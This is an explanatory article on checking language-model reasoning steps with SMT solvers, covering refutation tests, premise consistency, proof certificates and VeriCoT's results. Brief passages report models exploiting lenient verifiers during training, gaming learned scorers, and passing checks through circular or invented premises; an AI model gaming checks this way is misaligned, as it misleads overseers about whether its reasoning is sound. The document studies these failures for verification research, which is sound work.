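# Checking Language Model Reasoning Steps with SMT Solvers

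## Why intermediate steps are checked, and what a solver does

Large language models usually work on a hard question by writing out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before the answer. Step checking tests whether each step follows from the question and the steps before it. One way to do this is to translate the steps into formal logic and pass them to an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, a program that decides whether any assignment of values makes a logical formula true. Two widely used solvers are cvc5 and Z3, which Microsoft Research developed for verifying software.

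Suppose someone asks a model whether 7 is even, and the model writes:

1. If a number is divisible by 4, it is even.
2. 7 is not divisible by 4.
3. So 7 is not even.

Both premises and the conclusion are true, so a grader that compares the answer "no" with an answer key marks it right. But line 3 does not follow from lines 1 and 2. With 6 in place of 7, the same reasoning yields "6 is not even", which is false. Logicians call this mistake denying the antecedent, which means concluding "not Q" from "if P then Q" and "not P". A grader that looks only at the last line misses the mistake unless it leads to a wrong answer, as it does for 6.

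### Right answers from wrong steps

Models can reach the right answer to real test questions through incorrect steps. *Deductive Verification of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Ling, Fang and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which GPT-3.5 was asked how much more likely a die is to show a number above 3 than to show two even numbers in a row. The model counted two faces above 3 (there are three) and three ways to roll two even numbers (there are nine). It then subtracted 1/12 from 1/3 and got 25%. The correct calculation, 1/2 minus 1/4, also gives 25%.

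Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, had human annotators sort such cases in the output of a small model trained only on answer correctness. The most common type, with 34 cases, was an operation whose conditions the model had not checked, such as dividing by x without ruling out x = 0. Another 22 were numerical coincidences, such as cancelling the 6s in 16/64 to get 1/4. In 21 cases, which the paper calls "miracle steps", the correct expression appeared after confused working without being derived. When the researchers made the model answer without any working, its top 64 guesses included the right answer for 83% of the miracle-step problems, compared with 63% for the other types. They suspect that the model had partly memorized the answers.

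How often correct answers rest on flawed reasoning depends on the model and on how strict the grader is. *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) collected human grades for more than 5,000 model-written proofs. Requiring a correct proof as well as a correct answer lowered Gemini-2.5-Pro's accuracy by 8% and o3's by almost 30%. For three small models, *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) reports flawed reasoning behind 50–69% of correct answers, though that figure depends on the cutoff the study chose for its own reasoning score. Stronger models seem to do better. Mang and colleagues chose 32 questions because their small model had only ever solved them through unsound reasoning. On these questions, 12 of o4-mini's 25 correct answers rested on bad reasoning, compared with 4 of GPT-5's 29. The questions were deliberately hard, and newer models have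 since replaced both systems.

Intermediate steps also matter in training. If training rewards only the final answer, a chain of reasoning that reaches the right answer by luck gets the same reward as a sound one, and the model learns unsound shortcuts along with valid reasoning.

Correct steps do not guarantee a correct answer. *Correct Chains, Wrong Answers* (2026) describes 31 errors by Claude Sonnet 4 on logic problems in which every written step was correct but the declared answer was wrong, so a checker has to treat the final answer as one more step. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) argues that the written steps also often differ from the process that produced the answer. Checking the text can establish that the written argument is valid, but it cannot establish that the model reached its answer that way.

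### The logic

Propositional logic uses letters for whole statements and joins them with "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "if … then" (→). Let P stand for "7 is divisible by 4" and Q for "7 is even". The chain above becomes:

P → Q, ¬P, therefore ¬Q

Premises entail a conclusion if the conclusion is true in every case in which all the premises are true. There are four cases here, since P and Q can each be true or false. The premise ¬P leaves two of them, one with Q true and one with Q false. The premise P → Q holds in both, since logicians count an if-then statement as true whenever its first half is false. When P is false and Q is true, both premises hold but the conclusion is false, so the premises do not entail it. We know from arithmetic that 7 is not even, but that does not follow from the two premises.

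First-order logic adds objects, properties and the quantifiers "for all" (∀) and "there exists" (∃). Line 1 of the chain is a general rule, ∀x (DivisibleBy4(x) → Even(x)), which a reasoner has to apply to the number 7. Most steps that cite a law, definition or policy also apply a general rule to a particular case.

A formula is satisfiable if at least one assignment makes it true. Deciding whether a propositional formula is satisfiable is called the Boolean satisfiability problem, or SAT. A formula with n variables has 2ⁿ possible assignments, but practical solvers can avoid checking each one because every contradiction they reach lets them rule out a large group of assignments at once.

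Propositional logic has no rules for numbers, so a plain SAT solver treats "x > 5" and "x < 3" as two unrelated statements and can make both true. In SMT, a theory defines what such symbols mean. The theory of linear arithmetic, for example, supplies the rules for addition and "less than". Other theories cover arrays, text strings and the fixed-width numbers inside computers.

### What a solver does

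Users usually give a solver its formulas in SMT-LIB, a standard text language that puts each operator before its arguments. This script asks for two whole numbers whose sum is 3 and whose difference is 2:

```
(declare-const x Int)
(declare-const y Int)
(assert (= (+ x y) 3))
(assert (= (- x y) 2))
(check-sat)
```

The verdict is `unsat`, which means that no assignment works. Adding the two equations gives 2x = 5, which no whole number satisfies. If the user changes `Int` to `Real` in the first two lines, the theory changes from whole-number to real arithmetic. The verdict becomes `sat`, and the solver can supply the values x = 2.5 and y = 0.5. A third verdict, `unknown`, means that the solver could not decide. It may have run out of time, or the formulas may belong to a theory such as whole-number arithmetic with unrestricted multiplication, for which no algorithm can settle every case.

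Most SMT solvers use a design called DPLL(T), which alternates between two components. One looks for a way to assign true or false to each basic constraint so that the whole formula is true. The other checks whether those assignments are consistent with a theory, such as arithmetic. Suppose x and y are both at least 0, their sum is below 4, and either x or y is above 5. The first component may try making x above 5, but the second rejects this because the sum would then be above 4. Making y above 5 fails for the same reason, so the solver reports that the conditions can't all be met.

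1. The solver replaces each comparison with a letter. With A for "x > 5", B for "y > 5", C for "x + y < 4", D for "x ≥ 0" and E for "y ≥ 0", the conditions become (A ∨ B) ∧ C ∧ D ∧ E.
2. The Boolean search proposes an assignment that satisfies this formula, say A, C, D and E true and B false.
3. The arithmetic component looks at what the letters stand for. If x is above 5 and y is at least 0, the sum cannot be below 4. It reports that A, C and E conflict, and the solver adds the rule "not all of A, C and E".
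4. The Boolean search now has to make A false and B true. The arithmetic component finds the mirror-image conflict among B, C and D, and the solver adds that rule too.
5. No assignment is left, so the verdict is `unsat`.

Had the arithmetic component accepted any proposal, the verdict would have been `sat`, with numbers for x and y to show for it.

### Solving the problem or checking the steps

Researchers first combined solvers with large language models mainly so that the solver would do the reasoning instead of the model. In three systems from 2023, the model only translates the problem into formulas, and the solver finds the answer.

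Ye, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *SatLM*, split the work into parsing the text, planning a solution and carrying it out. A model writing a chain of thought does all three, but in SatLM the model only parses the text and Z3 does the rest. If the formulas contradict one another or allow several answers, the system can detect this and decline to answer. Pan, Albalak and colleagues (2023), in *Logic-LM*, chose a solver to suit the task, using Z3 for puzzles from the US law school admission test and Prover9, a first-order theorem prover, for problems in first-order logic. Olausson, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *LINC*, used Prover9 throughout and took a majority vote over ten translations of each problem.

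| Source | Model | Test | Chain of thought | With solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues | code-davinci-002 | Word problems with systems of equations | 46.5% | 69.4% |
| Ye and colleagues | code-davinci-002 | Law school admission puzzles | 23.5% | 35.0% |
| Pan and colleagues | GPT-4 | FOLIO (expert-written logic problems) | 70.6% | 78.9% |
| Pan and colleagues | GPT-4 | PrOntoQA (synthetic step-by-step deductions) | 98.8% | 83.2% |
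| Olausson and colleagues | GPT-4 | FOLIO | 75.3% | 72.5% |

The solver helped most on problems that required search, such as simultaneous equations. It did not help GPT-4 on PrOntoQA, where the task is to chain rules forward and the model already did that almost perfectly. The two FOLIO rows come from different portions of the dataset, and the small deficit in the last row is not statistically significant.

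Translation held all three systems back. Only 32.6% of GPT-4's translations of the law school puzzles ran in Z3, and Logic-LM used ordinary chain of thought for the rest. Feeding the solver's error messages back to the model raised the share to 39.8%, but as Pan and colleagues point out, a formula that runs may not represent the problem correctly. When LINC answered "true" or "false" on FOLIO, it was right 93% of the time, compared with 81% for chain of thought, but it correctly identified only 60% of the true and false cases, compared with 75%. A translation that drops a needed fact leaves the prover unable to conclude anything. Chain of thought had the opposite weakness of drawing conclusions that the premises didn't support. Given that students on an F1 visa must apply for a work permit and that Mike must apply for one, GPT-4 concluded that Mike has an F1 visa.

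A solver used as a checker is meant to catch errors like that. The model reasons in ordinary language, and a translator, usually also a language model, turns each step into a formula. The solver then looks for a case in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false. VeriCoT, whose test results come later, works roughly this way. The reader still gets an argument in plain words, and a failed check points to a particular step. Mistranslation can change the answer in a system like LINC, but in a step checker it produces a wrong verdict on a step and leaves the model's answer unchanged.

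### Checking steps without an SMT solver

The simplest alternative is an LLM judge, a language model that reads the reasoning and gives an opinion. In an early test by Ling and colleagues, GPT-3.5 was shown whole chains, half of them flawed. It approved nearly all of them and scored 52%, about the same as chance. Its score rose to 69% when it saw one step at a time with only the premises that step needed, but only to 57% when all the premises were left in. Judges have improved a great deal since. Dekoninck and colleagues measured 90.8% accuracy for GPT-5 on competition proofs, about the rate at which two human graders agreed with each other. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) found average accuracies between 76.6% and 87.7% across six models, with correct and incorrect proofs weighted equally. One stricter prompt lowered GPT-5.2's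 score by 27.3 points, largely because it made models reject correct proofs. When judges wrongly passed a proof, they had often repeated its faulty argument or filled in a missing part without saying so. Even a judge that is usually right cannot guarantee that a given verdict is correct. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) found that models often write inferences that they reject when shown the same inference on its own, which supports checking steps one at a time, whether the checker is a model or a solver.

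A second approach is to train a model, called a process reward model, to score steps. It learns from labelled examples, which are expensive to collect. PRM800K, a well-known set, has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. To save on human labelling, some developers label a step by how often continuations from it reach the correct answer. *Safe* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) calls this prospective verification, since the score estimates whether the chain will end well, not whether the step follows. The opening chain about the number 7 would score well on such a measure, because its bad step leads straight to the right answer. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that a learned scorer can also be gamed and that its judgments are opaque. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) tested a 4-billion-parameter model on a narrow family of rule-based tasks. It found that the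 model learned to exploit verifiers that erred towards acceptance, while verifiers that erred towards rejection only diluted the training signal, so erring towards rejection is safer if a developer must choose.

Proof assistants offer a formal guarantee, as solvers do, and a richer language. Lean is a programming language in which people state theorems and write proofs, and a small trusted program checks every inference. In Safe, GPT-4o turns each reasoning step into a Lean theorem, and a second model makes up to 16 attempts to prove it. Each step ends in one of four states: no check needed, translation failed, proved, or translated but not proved. The system proved just over 80% of its translated statements. Liu and colleagues then used the pattern of states, together with a process reward model, to pick the best of five solutions by Llama 3.1 to high-school competition problems. Accuracy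 was 60.0%, against 58.1% for the process reward model alone, but the method used roughly four to eight times as many model queries. Geometry and combinatorics were hard to express in Lean. The larger difficulty is interpreting a step that was translated but not proved, because the step may be wrong, the translation may be wrong, or the prover may have been too weak to find a proof that exists. An SMT solver working in linear arithmetic avoids the last problem because it can decide any formula given enough time, and when a step fails it can produce a numerical counterexample. However, its language is narrower, with little room for arguments such as proof by induction that Lean handles routinely.

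## What a solver's verdict proves about one reasoning step

SMT solvers only search for an assignment that makes a set of formulas true. They have no command for checking whether one statement follows from others, so a step checker uses the solver to test whether all the premises could be true while the step is false.

### The refutation test

Write Γ for the premises joined by "and", and S for the step. Γ entails S if S is true in every case in which Γ is true. That is the same as saying that no case makes Γ true and S false. S is false exactly when ¬S is true, so no case makes Γ ∧ ¬S true, and this is what the verdict `unsat` means. Each of these links holds in both directions, which gives the rule:

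Γ entails S exactly when Γ ∧ ¬S is unsat.

Logicians call this proof by refutation. The SMT-LIB (2026) standard describes the same method for testing an implication from p to q, which is to assert p and (not q) and then check satisfiability. Here is the test for the chain about the number 7:

```
(declare-const P Bool)    ; 7 is divisible by 4
(declare-const Q Bool)    ; 7 is even
(assert (=> P Q))
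(assert (not P))
(assert (not (not Q)))    ; the step "7 is not even", negated
(check-sat)
```

The solver returns `sat` with a counterexample in which P is false and Q is true. If the step had instead gone from "7 is not even" to "7 is not divisible by 4", the verdict would have been `unsat` and the step would have passed.

The choice of theory works like an unstated premise. The step from "age above 17" to "age at least 18" passes if the script declares the age as `Int` but fails with `Real`, because 17.5 is a counterexample.

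### Five outcomes from two queries

A failed test leaves open whether the premises rule the step out or merely fail to establish it. A second query, with the step itself in place of its negation, separates the two. Ganguly, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Sequent-Prover*, define five statuses for a claim, and they also test the premises on their own:

| Status | Premises alone | Premises and step | Premises and negated step |
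|---|---|---|---|
| Entailed | sat | sat | unsat |
| Contradicted | sat | unsat | sat |
| Consistent but not entailed | sat | sat | sat |
| Inconsistent premises | unsat | unsat | unsat |
| Undecided | No status can be assigned, because of an `unknown` verdict, a timeout or a script that does not run | | |

The last two columns are enough to tell the first four statuses apart. Whenever the premises are all true, the step is either true or false, so if the premises are consistent, at least one of those two queries is satisfiable. If both return `unsat`, the premises contradict one another.

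A checker benefits from this only if it reads both verdicts together. *VERGE* (Singh, Cassel and colleagues, 2026) uses four statuses, none of which is for inconsistent premises. It calls a claim contradictory if the premises and the claim are `unsat` together, and entailed if the premises and the negated claim are `unsat` together, so a claim tested against inconsistent premises fits both definitions. The paper's overall goal, as stated, avoids this problem because it requires a verified claim to be compatible with the premises as well as entailed by them, and no claim is compatible with premises that contradict one another.

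### A worked example

Feng, Weir and colleagues (2025), in *VERICOT*, explain their step checker with a question about whether a child called Charlie qualifies for a benefit in 2023. The model's reasoning has four steps:

1. Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob.
2. Charlie is at most 18 years old in 2023.
3. A child who is 18 or younger and lives with a parent qualifies.
4. Therefore Charlie qualifies.

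Step 2 needs a premise that connects ages with birth years. A language model supplies the common knowledge that a person's age is at most the current year minus the birth year. In the paper, this premise covers every person and every year, but the script below uses only the instance for Charlie in 2023, which is all step 2 needs. `push` and `pop` mark the start and end of a temporary assertion, so that one query does not affect the next.

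```
(set-logic QF_LIA)                 ; linear whole-number arithmetic
(declare-const born Int)
(declare-const age Int)            ; Charlie's age in 2023
(assert (= born 2005))
(assert (<= age (- 2023 born)))    ; at most year minus birth year

(push 1)
(assert (not (<= age 18)))         ; the step "at most 18", negated
(check-sat)                        ; unsat
(pop 1)
```

The premises limit the age to 18, so an age above 18 is impossible and the premises entail the step.

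Feng and colleagues then consider a mistaken step, "Charlie is at most 15". They write that their checker would report it as inconsistent because the premise about ages contradicts it. Running both queries after the same premises gives a different result:

```
(push 1)
(assert (<= age 15))               ; the mistaken step
(check-sat)                        ; sat, for example age = 15
(pop 1)

(push 1)
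(assert (not (<= age 15)))         ; the mistaken step, negated
(check-sat)                        ; sat, for example age = 16
(pop 1)
```

The step is consistent with the premise but not entailed by it. The premise sets only an upper limit, and 15 is below it. The formulas also allow Charlie to be 3, or even minus 40.

Human readers see a contradiction because they know the other half of the rule. Someone born in 2005 turns 18 during 2023 and is 17 until then, so the age is also at least the year minus the birth year minus one. Adding that lower limit changes the outcome:

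```
(assert (>= age (- 2023 born 1)))  ; at least year minus birth year minus one

(push 1)
(assert (<= age 15))               ; the mistaken step
(check-sat)                        ; unsat
(pop 1)

(push 1)
(assert (not (<= age 15)))         ; the mistaken step, negated
(check-sat)                        ; sat, for example age = 17
(pop 1)
```

Now the premises contradict the step. The checker would not pass "at most 15" in either run, but the difference matters if a language model can add premises, as it can in VeriCoT. With only the upper limit in place, the model could add "Charlie is 15" to support the step, and the solver would find no conflict with what was already established. The solver would reject that premise if both limits were in place.

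### From one step to the whole chain

Suppose a chain has premises Γ and steps S₁ to Sₙ, where Sₙ is the conclusion. If each step follows from Γ together with the steps before it, then Γ alone entails the conclusion.

To see why, take any case in which all the premises are true. S₁ is true in that case because Γ entails it. S₂ is then true as well, because Γ and S₁ together entail it. The same argument applies to each later step, up to Sₙ. We assumed only that the premises are true in this case, so the conclusion is true in every case where they are.

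In Charlie's chain, the premises are the facts about his birth and household, the rule about ages, and a sentence in a source document that grants the benefit to children under 21 who live with a parent. Step 3 is a weaker version of that sentence, and step 4 combines the first three steps. Anyone who accepts the premises therefore has to accept that Charlie qualifies.

The argument still works if the checker collects premises along the way, as VeriCoT does. A new premise can only remove cases, so a step that followed from the earlier premises still follows. However, a step that was consistent but not entailed may become entailed or contradicted, as "at most 15" did when the lower limit was added.

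The argument fails if the checker treats a rejected step as established. The checker can leave the step out, but then later steps that rely on it will probably fail too, so a single mistake may produce several rejections. Or it can keep the step as an assumption. Later steps can then pass, but the proof depends on that assumption.

A failed step does not make the conclusion false. If Charlie's chain had said "at most 15" in step 2, the final answer would still have been right, because the premises imply he is under 21. A checker can detect this with one more query that tests the negated conclusion against the premises alone. If the verdict is `unsat`, the answer follows from the premises even though the written argument was faulty. Conversely, if the source document is out of date and the age limit is now 16, every step of the original chain still passes, but the conclusion may be false.

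### Inconsistent premises

If no case makes all the premises true, then none makes them true together with a negated step. The refutation test therefore returns `unsat` and passes every step. Logicians call such an entailment vacuous.

Suppose a second document lists Charlie as 20 years old in 2023. Given the rule about ages, this contradicts the premise that he was born in 2005, so the solver will confirm both that Charlie qualifies for the benefit and that he does not. A checker that draws its premises from several documents, or lets a language model add them, can have this problem without any sign of it in the verdicts.

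Testing the premises for consistency prevents a step from passing only because its premises contradict each other, provided the test covers all of them at once. VeriCoT discards any proposed premise that conflicts with what it has already established, then checks the remaining premises together. The second check is necessary because "Charlie is 17" and "Charlie is 18" are each compatible with a birth year of 2005 but not with each other.

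Solvers can also help diagnose a vacuous result. After an `unsat` verdict, the command `get-unsat-core` returns a contradictory subset of the assertions. Under the SMT-LIB standard, only assertions that the user has named can appear in this core, so a checker has to name them all to get a complete core. If the negated step is missing from a complete core, the premises contradict one another without it. The premises may still contradict one another when the core includes the negated step, because a core can contain more assertions than the contradiction needs, as cvc5's tutorial *SMT Solver Outputs* explains.

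### Circular premises

A step also passes automatically if one of the premises restates it. The solver then tests S ∧ ¬S, which is `unsat` for any S. The step does follow from the premises, but the check adds no support for it.

This happens in the first step of Charlie's chain. VeriCoT starts with no established statements, so it prompts a language model for a premise that supports the step, and the model returns one identical to the step. This is harmless if the question states those facts, because the step only repeats them. In a version of the example that Feng and colleagues print later in the paper, though, the context states that Charlie lives with Bob but not that Bob is his parent. A premise copied from the step would add that fact, and the solver would not flag it.

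Logic alone cannot distinguish circular premises from proper ones. Rejecting every premise that entails the step by itself would also reject the support for step 3, where the rule for children under 21 entails the rule for children of 18 or younger. Citing a general rule to support a narrower one is a normal way to argue. The premise is acceptable because it appears in the source document.

A model that is free to invent premises can get any step past the solver unless the established statements contradict it, because the model can propose the step itself as a premise. That premise passes the consistency test and entails the step. A checker therefore needs some way to establish where each premise came from. In VeriCoT, Feng and colleagues use an LLM judge to compare premises from a document with its text and to decide whether premises from common knowledge are acceptable. A VeriCoT verdict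 thus combines a proof with the judge's assessment of its premises.

### Undecided steps

When a solver returns `unknown`, the command `(get-info :reason-unknown)` asks it for the cause.

Even propositional satisfiability, the simplest kind of satisfiability problem, can be hard. It is NP-complete, so a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP. No one knows whether such an algorithm exists, but researchers used to assume the exponential time hypothesis, which would rule one out. Under that hypothesis, solving 3-SAT, a restricted form of the problem, takes at least 2^(cn) time for n variables and some fixed c above zero. An OpenAI algorithm refuted the hypothesis in October 2026, as Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains. The algorithm doesn't make solvers faster, because Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation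 of ETH* that it amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

A single reasoning step usually involves only a few variables, so the size of the formula seldom causes trouble. The kinds of operations and rules it contains are more likely to. No algorithm can settle every problem that involves general rules with "for all", and the same is true of unrestricted multiplication of whole numbers. Barrett, de Moura and Fontaine explain in *Proofs in Satisfiability Modulo Theories* that solvers mostly handle "for all" rules by heuristic instantiation, which means choosing particular values to substitute for the variable.

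This makes some verdicts easier to reach than others. To prove step 2 from the full rule about ages, a solver needs only the rule's instance for Charlie in 2023. To show that the same premises are consistent, it has to assign every person an age in every year so that the rule holds. A solver may therefore quickly return `unsat` for the premises and the negated step together, yet return `unknown` for the premises alone. In that case, either the step follows from consistent premises or it passes only because the premises contradict one another. Under the definitions of Ganguly and colleagues, the step counts as entailed only once the solver has confirmed that the premises are satisfiable.

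If the premises and the negated step are `sat` together, the step does not follow, even if the other query is undecided. But if the query with the negated step is undecided, the checker has not learned whether the step follows. Accepting the step would give up the guarantee that accepted steps follow from their premises, while treating it as an error would penalize valid reasoning that is hard to check.

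Some systems avoid the problem by restricting the language. VERGE, by Singh and colleagues, keeps its formulas free of quantifiers and uses only linear whole-number arithmetic and uninterpreted functions, whose only built-in property is that equal inputs give equal outputs. When the model revises a translation, VERGE also checks that the new formula entails the old one, but only over a finite list of the people and things named in the text. A rule about everyone then becomes a separate rule for each name on the list, so a solver can always decide the check given enough time. If a query times out anyway, VERGE passes the claim to a group of LLM judges and uses their vote instead of a proof.

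### Checking the solver

All of this assumes that the solver's verdict is correct, but solvers are large programs and contain bugs. *Once4All* (2025), which used language models to write generators of test formulas, reports four soundness bugs, meaning errors that lead to a wrong verdict. Three were in Z3 and one was in cvc5. Among the bugs of all kinds that it found in Z3, three had gone unnoticed for more than six years. *Typed Template Fuzzing* (2026) describes a formula containing a cosine that Z3 wrongly declared satisfiable, a bug that Z3's developers quickly fixed. In a step checker, a false `sat` on the refutation test would reject a valid step, while a false `unsat` would do more damage by approving an invalid one.

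A `sat` verdict is usually easy to verify when the formulas have no quantifiers, because the solver supplies values that anyone can substitute into them. When the only premise was that the age is at most 18, the counterexample to "at most 15" was an age of 16, which satisfies the premise but not the conclusion. An `unsat` verdict comes with no such example, so the solver has to produce a proof, also called a certificate, that a separate program can check.

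The certificate for step 2 is short. The negated step says that the age is not at most 18, which for whole numbers means at least 19. Moving the unknowns to the left gives three inequalities:

- age + born ≤ 2023 (the rule about ages)
- −born ≤ −2005 (the birth year)
- −age ≤ −19 (the negated step)

Adding the inequalities cancels both unknowns and leaves 0 ≤ −1, which is false. Farkas' lemma guarantees that if a set of linear inequalities over the real numbers has no solution, multiplying them by suitable numbers and adding the results produces a contradiction like this one. Here every multiplier is 1. The solver may have to search for the multipliers, but the checker only has to multiply, add and compare. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) extends Z3 to write certificates of this kind. They list one multiplier for each inequality and use other rules for Boolean logic, equality and quantifiers.

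With a certificate, users have to trust the small checker instead of the solver. Barrett and colleagues describe a bug in CVC3, an older solver, that appeared during a 2007 competition. Checking CVC3's proofs in the proof assistant HOL Light quickly revealed the cause, a faulty rule that had been in the solver for years.

Certificates don't yet cover everything that solvers can do. SMT-LIB has a command that requests a proof but leaves the format to each solver, so a checker built for one may not work with another. *Lean-SMT* (2025) tested a tool that replays cvc5's proofs in Lean. In the same tests, Ethos, a separate checker, verified 98% of the proofs it received. Some cvc5 proofs contain holes, which are steps without a justification, and both tools check only the steps around them. A hole always fails the check in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, but its checker accepts only the part of SMT-LIB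 that Verus, a tool for verifying Rust programs, produces.

*ProofSketcher* (2026) applies this approach to language model reasoning. It accepts a solver's result only if a small trusted checker can verify the certificate. The certificate applies to the formula the solver received, which may not match the sentence the model wrote. If a model writes "Charlie is at most 15" and the translator turns it into `(<= age 18)`, the solver will return `unsat` for the formula's negation, and the certificate will be valid.

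## Tests of solver checks on finished reasoning

The easiest way to test a step checker is to run it on finished chains of thought and see whether chains that pass end in correct answers more often than chains that fail. A more direct test compares the checker's verdicts with human labels on each step, but writing those labels takes more work.

Feng and colleagues at Amazon Web Services and the University of Pennsylvania used the test that needs fewer resources for VeriCoT, the checker from the Charlie example. They released the paper in November 2025 and published it at ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference.

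### How VeriCoT checks a chain

VeriCoT keeps a set of accepted formulas, which starts out empty. It takes each step through up to five stages:

1. A language model translates the step into SMT-LIB, using only names that already exist. If part of the step needs a new name, the model declares one and tries again, up to three times.
2. Z3 checks whether the accepted formulas contradict the step.
3. Z3 checks whether the accepted formulas entail the step. If they do, VeriCoT accepts it and moves on.
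4. If the accepted formulas do neither, a language model proposes premises from the question, the source document or common knowledge. VeriCoT translates them and drops any that conflict with the accepted formulas.
5. An LLM judge can review the remaining premises, though this is optional. Z3 then checks whether they are enough to entail the step.

The shared vocabulary matters because a solver does not interpret the meaning of names. If one formula called Charlie's age `age` and another called it `years_old`, Z3 would treat the two as unrelated variables, and a valid step could fail the check.

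A failed step gets one of three labels. "Untranslatable" means that the model could not write the step as a formula, "contradiction" means that the accepted formulas rule it out, and "ungrounded" means that VeriCoT found no premises that entail it. A chain passes only if every step does. Feng and colleagues print an example of each failure, and in all three the model's final answer was correct:

- **Ungrounded:** In a puzzle about animals, the model remarked that the mouse eating the tiger was the only case of one animal eating another. The puzzle also says that the rabbit eats the dog, so the remark was false, but the argument did not need it.
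- **Contradiction:** The question was whether connexin hemichannels, a type of pore in cell membranes, can deliver drugs. The model wrote that they admit molecules of up to 1,000 daltons, then concluded that they admit large therapeutic molecules, which weigh more than that.
- **Untranslatable:** In a tax question, the model wrote that "there might be jurisdictional implications". The translator had no way to express a mere possibility, so the chain failed because of an aside.

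### What happens after a step fails

The published algorithm skips untranslatable and contradictory steps but adds ungrounded steps to the accepted formulas, along with any premises the model proposed for them. Later steps are then checked as if the ungrounded ones were true, so they can pass, but the chain as a whole still fails.

Keeping ungrounded steps can also make the accepted formulas contradictory, because VeriCoT compares new premises with the formulas it has already accepted but not with the step they are meant to support. Suppose step 2 of Charlie's chain says "at most 15", and the model proposes both the upper and the lower limit on his age as premises. Both are compatible with his birth year, so VeriCoT keeps them. They do not entail the step, so VeriCoT labels it ungrounded and then adds all three formulas. The accepted formulas now imply that Charlie is at least 17 and at most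 15. Contradictory formulas entail the negation of every later step, and VeriCoT checks for contradictions first, so it would apply the label "contradiction" to every later step it can translate.

The VeriCoT software may not follow the published algorithm exactly. In the animal puzzle, the printed formulas include both "the rabbit eats the dog" and the false remark that rules it out. If VeriCoT had kept both, the next three steps should have failed as contradictions, but the paper reports that they passed.

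Those three passes show little in any case. The formula for step 3 amounts to "if the tiger visits the mouse, and any visitor makes the mouse big, then the mouse is big", which is true whatever the facts are. The formulas for steps 4 and 5 have the same form. None of the formulas states the model's conclusion, that the mouse visits the rabbit.

### Pass rates and correct answers

Claude 3.5 Sonnet did the translating and proposed the premises in the main experiments. There were three test sets:

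- ProofWriter, with 400 puzzles built from artificial facts and rules. Feng and colleagues left out questions whose answer is "unknown".
- BioASQ, with 340 biomedical questions and research abstracts to answer them from.
- LegalBench-SARA, with 367 questions about applying tax statutes.

| Test set | Chains that passed | Correct answers, all chains | Correct answers, passed chains | Correct answers, failed chains |
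|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | 45.2% | 75.8% | 94.1% | 61% |
| BioASQ | 25.3% | 81.4% | 84.3% | 80% |
| LegalBench-SARA | 15.2% | 80.0% | 87.0% | 79% |

The last column is calculated from the other three and is not in the paper. It shows that passed chains were right far more often than failed ones on ProofWriter. On BioASQ the gap is about 4 points, and only about 86 chains passed, so chance could easily explain it. On LegalBench-SARA the gap is 8 points, but only about 56 chains passed, so it could also be chance. Only the results on the artificial puzzles clearly support Feng and colleagues' description of a pass as a strong predictor of a correct answer.

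On the two realistic test sets, about 74% of chains with correct answers failed the solver check on BioASQ and more than 80% failed on LegalBench-SARA. Some of these chains probably contained faulty steps. "Ungrounded" was the most common reason for failure.

Depending on the test set, the LLM judge accepted 87% to 96% of the premises from documents and 84% to 93% of those from common knowledge. It rated about four in five of the common-knowledge premises as necessary. Premises still need scrutiny, because these figures are only a model's ratings. In the tax example, the model supported the step that a section of the statute covers all agricultural labor with the "common knowledge" premise that the section covers anyone who performs agricultural labor. The premise restates the step, so the step was bound to pass.

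### Comparison with simpler checkers

Feng and colleagues compared VeriCoT with three alternatives. Explanation-Refiner, from 2024, translates an explanation into logic and uses a theorem prover's feedback to repair it. It was built to explain why one sentence follows from another, so they adapted it by treating the chain of thought as the explanation. The direct SMT baseline has the model sort the steps by type and write all the formulas in one pass. It tests inferences for entailment, but a step that states a premise only has to be consistent with the rest. The third, VeriCoT without premise generation, uses the same tests as the direct baseline.

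Each cell gives the share of chains that passed, followed by the share of those with correct answers:

| Checker | ProofWriter | BioASQ | LegalBench-SARA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation-Refiner | 14.8% / 83.3% | 1.5% / 80.0% | 6.8% / 92.0% |
| Direct SMT baseline | 10.0% / 96.1% | 5.9% / 72.2% | 4.8% / 94.1% |
| VeriCoT without premise generation | 3.3% / 100% | 2.9% / 57.1% | 0.6% / 50.0% |
| VeriCoT | 45.2% / 94.1% | 25.3% / 84.3% | 15.2% / 87.0% |

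VeriCoT passes many more chains than the alternatives, but the chains it passes are not consistently more likely to be right. Passed chains were right slightly more often with the direct baseline on ProofWriter, and more often with two of the alternatives on LegalBench-SARA. However, many of the baseline figures come from very few chains. For example, VeriCoT without premise generation passed only about two of the 367 tax chains.

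Premise generation therefore accounts for most of VeriCoT's coverage. People and language models both leave out obvious premises when they argue, so a checker that cannot supply them will reject most ordinary reasoning.

### Revision and fine-tuning

In another experiment, the model was given the details of each failed check and revised its chain. With solver feedback alone, the pass rate rose from 45.2% to 60.1% on ProofWriter, from 25.3% to 33.4% on BioASQ and from 15.2% to 25.2% on LegalBench-SARA. Revision reduced contradictions and ungrounded steps, but the rate of translation failures stayed about the same.

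Answer accuracy improved much less than pass rates. It rose from 81.4% to 82.0% on BioASQ and from 80.0% to 81.4% on LegalBench-SARA, but fell from 75.8% to 74.1% on ProofWriter. When the feedback also included the LLM judge's opinions of the premises, ProofWriter accuracy fell further, to 73.7%. Revision seems to have helped some wrong chains pass. If the chains that had already passed stayed the same, about 78% of the newly passing ProofWriter chains had correct answers, compared with 94% of those that passed before revision.

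The version without premise generation gained the most from revision. Its pass rate rose from 3.3% to 30.7% on ProofWriter and from 0.6% to 16.1% on LegalBench-SARA, probably because the model began writing out its premises as steps. This version only requires such steps to be consistent with the others.

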